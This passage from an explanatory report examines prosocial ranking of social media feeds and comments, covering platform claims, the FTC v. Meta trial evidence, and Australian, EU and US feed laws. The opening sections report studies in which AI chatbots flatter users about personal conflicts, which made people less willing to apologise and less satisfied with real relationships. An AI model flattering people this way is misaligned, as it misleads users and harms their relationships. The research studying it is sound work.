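| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Participant's own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, where willingness to make amends fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants apologised or admitted fault after an endorsing reply, compared with 75% after a disapproving one. The endorsing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect. People also rated the endorsing replies as better and said they were more likely to come back for advice, so a ranking trained on such ratings would favour flattery.

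Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The gap could therefore come from flattery making people stubborn, criticism making them apologetic, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared flattering AI with neutral AI in an experiment with 1,099 people. A single flattering conversation did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. Blame is not the same as willingness to apologise, but this result suggests that a lack of criticism may cause much of the harm.

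Ibrahim and colleagues' main study followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom discussed personal matters with an AI every other day. Those with a flattering AI were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives at the end than those with a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with other people. They felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people around them, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of their lower satisfaction. In a separate test of 500 people, 55% preferred the flattering AI to a neutral and a challenging one.

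Some evidence also suggests that flattery need not distort decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people tasks drawn from 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest or how much to give away, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an AI, which offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. After the chat, people with opposite leanings were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat, and answers to questions with a correct solution became more accurate. Most of this benefit disappeared when the AI was instructed to flatter more, and participants enjoyed that version less. The most likely explanation is that the useful information in the advice outweighed the flattery.

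People also seem to notice when approval goes too far. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people trusted the AI more when its replies were neutral or mildly affirming than when they were critical or flattering. This is consistent with the finding that people preferred endorsement to disapproval, because the study that found this did not offer anything in between.

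### From chatbots to comment threads

In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues that bears directly on comments by people, a reply had much the same effect on participants' judgement whether they were told that a person or an AI had written it. So the effect probably doesn't depend on readers thinking a machine wrote the reply. However, an AI had written all the replies, the conflict was imaginary, and each participant read only one reply.

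Comments in real threads are often short. One like "You did nothing wrong, ignore him" offers approval without the useful information that seems to have protected people in the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann. But many people comment in a thread, and some of them will disagree. Strangers on the Reddit forum are quite willing to tell someone they behaved badly.

Ranking can remove this protection. Suppose someone describes an argument with his sister, and 30 people sympathise while ten politely explain why she might be upset. If the site ranks comments by compassion and most readers look at only ten, he may see only sympathy, much as he would from a flattering chatbot. Nobody has tested this with real comments, but the comparison with neutral AI suggests that losing the ten dissenters could matter more than gaining the sympathy.

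A site can reduce the risk by promoting constructive comments along with supportive ones and keeping at least one reasoned disagreement near the top. It can also distinguish comfort from endorsement when it defines what to promote. For example, a commenter who writes "That sounds like a miserable week. Have you asked your sister how she saw it?" supports the poster without telling him he was right.

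## Who controls the feed: platforms, users and the law

A platform can reorder posts and comments for everyone who uses it. Users can change only what its settings allow, and governments can require certain settings or penalise platforms for harm that their ranking causes. Any of the three could bring prosocial ranking into wider use. So far, companies have measured the effects of only some of the changes they have announced. Users have mostly gained some influence over which topics they see, and legislators have concentrated on helping people turn recommendations off.

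### What companies have announced

Pinterest, where people collect pictures of recipes, clothes and furniture, presents itself as more positive than other social media. Its chief executive, Bill Ready, has said that the company tunes its software for positivity and considers deliberate actions, such as saving a picture, as well as how long people look. Saving a recipe probably reflects a more considered choice than spending a long time looking at an argument. But few people go to Pinterest to argue, so its experience is a poor guide to how this approach would work in discussions of contentious topics.

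In January 2025 Elon Musk said that X was promoting too much negativity, which increased the time people spent there but not the time they were glad to have spent. He wanted to maximise "unregretted user-seconds". Supporters of prosocial ranking want something similar, but Musk did not explain how X would measure regret, which cannot be measured from viewing time alone. X's former head of product later described a tenfold fall in ragebait but gave no supporting figures.

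Outsiders can judge such claims only if the company discloses what it changed, who kept the old version, and how the two groups differed. Companies often run tests of this kind. *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an opinion from the US District Court for the District of Columbia, describes one in which Meta gave Reels, its short recommended videos, to most Instagram users and withheld them from a control group. People with Reels spent 48% more time on Instagram and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. The result came out at trial because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, had sued Meta. A company could test a ranking that favours supportive comments in the same way and publish the result voluntarily.

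### When a company gains or loses

A platform that lives on advertising earns roughly:

revenue = users × hours per user × ads per hour × price per ad

Suppose a prosocial ranking cut the time people spend by 2%, about the same as the borderline loss across three platforms in the trial by Stray and colleagues. Revenue would also fall by about 2% unless something else that determines revenue rose. Meta sold $161 billion of advertising in 2024, so a 2% loss across all its products would cost it about $3.2 billion a year. It could make up the loss by keeping about 2% more users or by charging advertisers about 2% more to appear in calmer surroundings.

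Meta already accepts some loss of users' time when it makes more money as a result. In an experiment described in the opinion of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, a small group of people who saw no ads spent 7% more time on Facebook. Meta shows ads to everyone else because they bring in far more money than the lost time would. A prosocial ranking that reduced time on Facebook by as much would need to bring in money some other way.

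When Facebook showed some users 20% more content from friends and others 20% less, the time they spent on the platform hardly changed. A company may therefore be able to make some changes for its users' benefit without reducing the time they spend there, although this test measured neither well-being nor the tone of what people saw.

Dissatisfied users put little financial pressure on Meta. In its surveys, fewer people than in earlier years thought that its apps cared about users or were good for the world. But the company found no significant, consistent link between these answers and its advertising revenue or how often people posted, commented or liked. The judge accepted Meta's explanation that the answers mostly follow news coverage of the company. If so, a more pleasant feed might not improve the survey results.

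Subscriptions are unlikely to free Meta from this calculation. It sells ad-free versions of its apps in Europe for €7.99 a month, and fewer than 0.01% of users have bought one. People might be more willing to pay for a kinder feed than for one without ads.

### Choosing topics and choosing tone

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" feature shows people a list of their predicted interests and lets them edit it. Instagram began testing it for Reels in October 2025, added it to the Explore page in April 2026, and extended it to the main feed that June, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*.

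Topic controls let users choose the subjects in their feed but not the tone of the posts. A user who adds cycling may see both a patient guide to mending a puncture and a post calling drivers murderers. A user who removes politics loses careful arguments as well as insults. Topic controls can still help people who find a whole subject distressing, such as someone recovering from an eating disorder who wants no posts about dieting.

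Facebook's newer controls could in principle let users influence the tone of what they see. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Facebook let users describe in plain language what they want in the main feed and Reels. When someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about it. Sam could type "more cycling, but nobody insulting anyone". However, Facebook's examples concern interests, and outsiders have not tested whether its software would follow the part about insults. Hutchinson describes both tools as controlling posts and videos, not the order of comments underneath.

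He gives no figures for how many people use them. In 2024 Tom Cunningham and colleagues from industry and universities reviewed the public evidence on ranking and found that few people tend to use such controls. Those who did made choices that matched well with what people say in surveys about the quality of posts. How many people use a control probably depends on how easy it is to find. About a quarter of the X users whom Gauthier and colleagues recruited already used the chronological feed, which has its own tab at the top of the app.

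Feed controls that few people use also have limited effect on everyone else. If 3% of users ask for less hostility, they may get calmer feeds, but a politician writing for the other 97% has little reason to change tone. Default settings reach far more people, so legislators have begun to regulate them.

### Australia's choice of default feed

On 8 September 2026 the Australian government published a draft law that included a measure called My Feed, My Way. According to *My feed, My Way*, the announcement by Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells, platforms would have to notify new and existing users and ask them to choose what they see when they open the app. People over 16 could keep personalised recommendations or see posts from the friends and creators they follow.

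Australia's measure lets users pick their default feed themselves, though some coverage, such as Hutchinson's *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (2026), wrongly called it a switch to chronological defaults. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the measure doesn't specify the order of posts. Unless the detailed rules forbid it, a platform could take posts from followed accounts and still rank them by engagement.

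Many apps already have a tab for followed accounts but return people to recommendations at the next visit. The main advance in the Australian plan is that people who choose followed accounts should still see them first when they come back.

The Greens, a small party whose votes the government needed in the Senate, had wanted platforms to get explicit consent before showing anyone recommendations, according to Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*. Under that rule, people who ignored the question would have had a feed without recommendations, which would probably have affected many more people. The minister, Anika Wells, ruled out making recommendations opt-in, as Rintoul reports in *Social media laws*.

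Parliament passed the law on 25 November 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the House of Representatives, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The law did not immediately change anything for users. The government announced a 12-month transition for the wider law, and the minister still has to specify which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work.

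The rest of the law imposes a "duty of care", which requires online services to prevent foreseeable serious harm. A court can fine a company up to A$109.2 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For Meta, 5% of its 2024 advertising revenue alone is about US$8 billion, more than twice the cost of the 2% loss of time in the example above. A fine that large could make a safer ranking the cheaper option. According to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), the official review behind the law recommended a duty of care partly to counter companies' incentive to maximise engagement.

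But a company can comply by showing less harmful material. The duty gives it no particular reason to show more supportive comments.

### European and American rules

The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, requires platforms to explain in plain language the main factors behind their recommendations. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that does not use profiling, which means predicting a person's interests from their data. The Next Web's *Australia will make platforms prompt users to switch off algorithmic feeds* notes that nobody has to draw users' attention to this option. The campaign group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to make the option easier for Dutch users to find and to stop resetting their choice.

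The largest platforms must also assess the risks their systems pose to fundamental rights, public debate and mental well-being, among other things, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The act lists changing the ranking as one such step, so a platform could present prosocial ranking as a way to comply, although the act doesn't require it. The Australian duty is narrower. The Australian university UTS (2026) sees little sign that the duty will extend in practice to risks to democracy, media freedom or freedom of expression.

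In the United States, most of the recent changes concern minors. California and New York passed laws in 2024 that bar platforms from giving children personalised feeds without a parent's consent. As part of a multi-billion-dollar settlement with US states, Meta agreed in August 2026 to let teenagers choose a non-personalised feed, according to *The push to stop algorithms controlling social media feeds has begun* (Bradbury, 2026). Tech and Social Cohesion describes the same option as chronological.

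A non-personalised feed can still rank posts by engagement. For example, a feed that showed everyone in the country the same most-commented posts could be full of arguments.

| Measure | Who can choose | Alternative to recommendations | Order of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian law | People over 16 | Posts from accounts they follow, as the default | Not specified so far |
| EU Digital Services Act | Users of the largest platforms | A feed without profiling | Not specified |
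| Meta's US settlement | Teenagers | A non-personalised feed | Chronological, according to Tech and Social Cohesion |

### What a chronological feed leaves out

A chronological feed removes one advantage of hostility, because angry replies no longer push an insult higher. In the audit by Milli and colleagues, the newest tweets from followed accounts were less angry than the tweets selected by Twitter's ranking algorithm.

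A strictly chronological feed shows the newest posts first, so supportive posts get no advantage. If a neighbour offers help at 9:00 and someone insults her at 9:01, the insult appears first. The feed also favours people who post often. If Sam follows 20 friends who each post once a day and two political commentators who each post 40 times a day, the commentators supply 80 of the 100 daily posts in his feed. A prosocial ranking could move his friends' posts up.

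The feed also depends on whom people follow, and earlier recommendations may have influenced those choices, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X. A rule about posts doesn't necessarily affect comments. For example, a user could open a friend's post in a chronological feed and find the comments below it sorted by predicted replies.

An expert quoted by the science news service Scimex (2026) says that harmful experiences online also come from peers, social norms and users' own choices. In this view, My Feed, My Way gives people control over only one part of a much larger system.

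### Judging feeds by their long-term value

*Better Feeds*, a 2025 report from Georgetown University's Knight-Georgetown Institute, proposes judging feeds by long-term user value, meaning how well they serve what people want for themselves when they think about it rather than what they click on in the moment. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee, calls such considered preferences "what they want to want".

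The report recommends that platforms disclose how they measure long-term value and let people choose between several feeds, including at least one designed to promote that value. Minors would get such a feed by default. Platforms would also have to keep a random group of users on the old design for at least a year after a change, publish how the groups differ, and pay for independent audits.

Meta's test of Reels shows that companies can already run the necessary experiments. The results disclosed at trial covered time spent, visits and whether people kept using the app. Under the *Better Feeds* approach, Meta would also have to find out whether, a year later, people with Reels were glad they had spent the extra time.

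The judge in the FTC's case took the opposite view of what people want. Users told Meta in surveys that they would like more posts from friends, but he wrote that "their actions tell a different story", citing the popularity of Reels and the test in which showing 20% more friends' content left time spent unchanged. This is reasonable evidence about which apps compete for people's time, which was the question before him, but weaker evidence about what people value. People could enjoy a feed more without using it for longer, and they could spend 48% more time on videos they later wish they had not watched.

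Long-term user value is also a limited standard for promoting supportive comments, because it covers only the effects on the reader. Someone may be content for years with a feed that mocks their opponents. A platform that wanted to protect those opponents would have to measure the effects on them too.

### The free-speech objection

Critics of the Australian law say it will lead platforms to suppress lawful opinions. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called it "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election, ABC News reports. David Brat, the US ambassador, argued that vaguely defined harms and very large fines would push companies to censor. According to the Office of Impact Analysis, the government department responsible for the law also listed stricter moderation than intended as a possible side effect, and planned to reduce the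 risk with guidance.

This objection applies to the duty to prevent harm, but only weakly to the choice of default feed, which works the same way whatever the posts contain.

A law that required platforms to promote supportive comments would be much harder to defend. Officials or judges would have to define compassion and respect, and a government could easily see criticism of itself as unconstructive. People who describe mistreatment angrily could lose readers because of the law. It would probably also be unconstitutional in the United States. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles a feed according to its own standards for content. The Court left open whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. The ruling also protects a company that chooses to promote supportive comments.

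Supporters of regulation reply that somebody always decides what a feed promotes, or, as Tech and Social Cohesion puts it, "there are no neutral recommender systems". That is true, but people can leave a platform whose choices they dislike more easily than they can leave a country. Governments can avoid most of the difficulty by requiring companies to disclose what a ranking rewards, test its effects and let users change it, rather than deciding which comments are good. Even disclosure can be contentious. X has sued California over a law that required reports on its moderation of content such as hate speech.

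### Fewer friends in the feed

All these measures matter less for supportive exchange between friends if people now see little from their friends. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, in January 2025 Americans spent 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time viewing content from friends. The Prosocial Design Network describes these figures as also covering followed accounts, but the court applies them only to friends and uses the term "connected content" for posts from any account a user has friended or followed.

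Meta had a reason to stress low figures, because they helped it argue that it competes with TikTok and YouTube and so has no monopoly. However, the figures come from Meta's internal breakdowns of how people use its apps, and the judge relied on them after a trial of more than six weeks. The case is now on appeal (Shopifreaks, *Meta tells the appeals court the FTC’s monopoly case fails*, 2026).

Recommended videos from strangers now make up most of the rest. Between early 2023 and January 2025, the share of time that Americans spent on friends' content fell by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram. Ranking is only part of the reason, because people also post less in public. An Instagram presentation included the warning, "We are running out of [friends and family] inventory to show our users." An Australian who chooses a feed of followed accounts may therefore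 see mostly creators, publishers and companies.

This weakens one of the better-supported routes to well-being, since Burke and Kraut linked comments from close friends to much larger gains than comments from acquaintances. Ranking comments by tone could still improve the threads under popular videos, where most commenters are strangers. But a supportive comment probably does less than it once did to spread the post it answers. Petter Törnberg and Richard Rogers, in work summarised by the Prosocial Design Network, write that platforms now rely less on likes and comments than on how long people watch, whether they finish and whether they pause while scrolling.

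Friends have moved much of their conversation to private messages and group chats. A chat shows messages in the order people send them, so there is no ranking to improve. On an encrypted service such as WhatsApp, the company also cannot read the messages to score them. Encouraging support in these chats would depend on the members, whoever runs the group, or software on their own phones.

Researchers cannot easily observe these groups, and Törnberg and Rogers suggest returning to slower methods such as interviews and ethnography. Conversations with AI chatbots are also hard to observe. In 2025, 52% of American adults said they used chatbots, while 35% said in 2023 that they had posted on Facebook. Someone who asks a chatbot for comfort instead of posting about a bad week gives friends no chance to reply.
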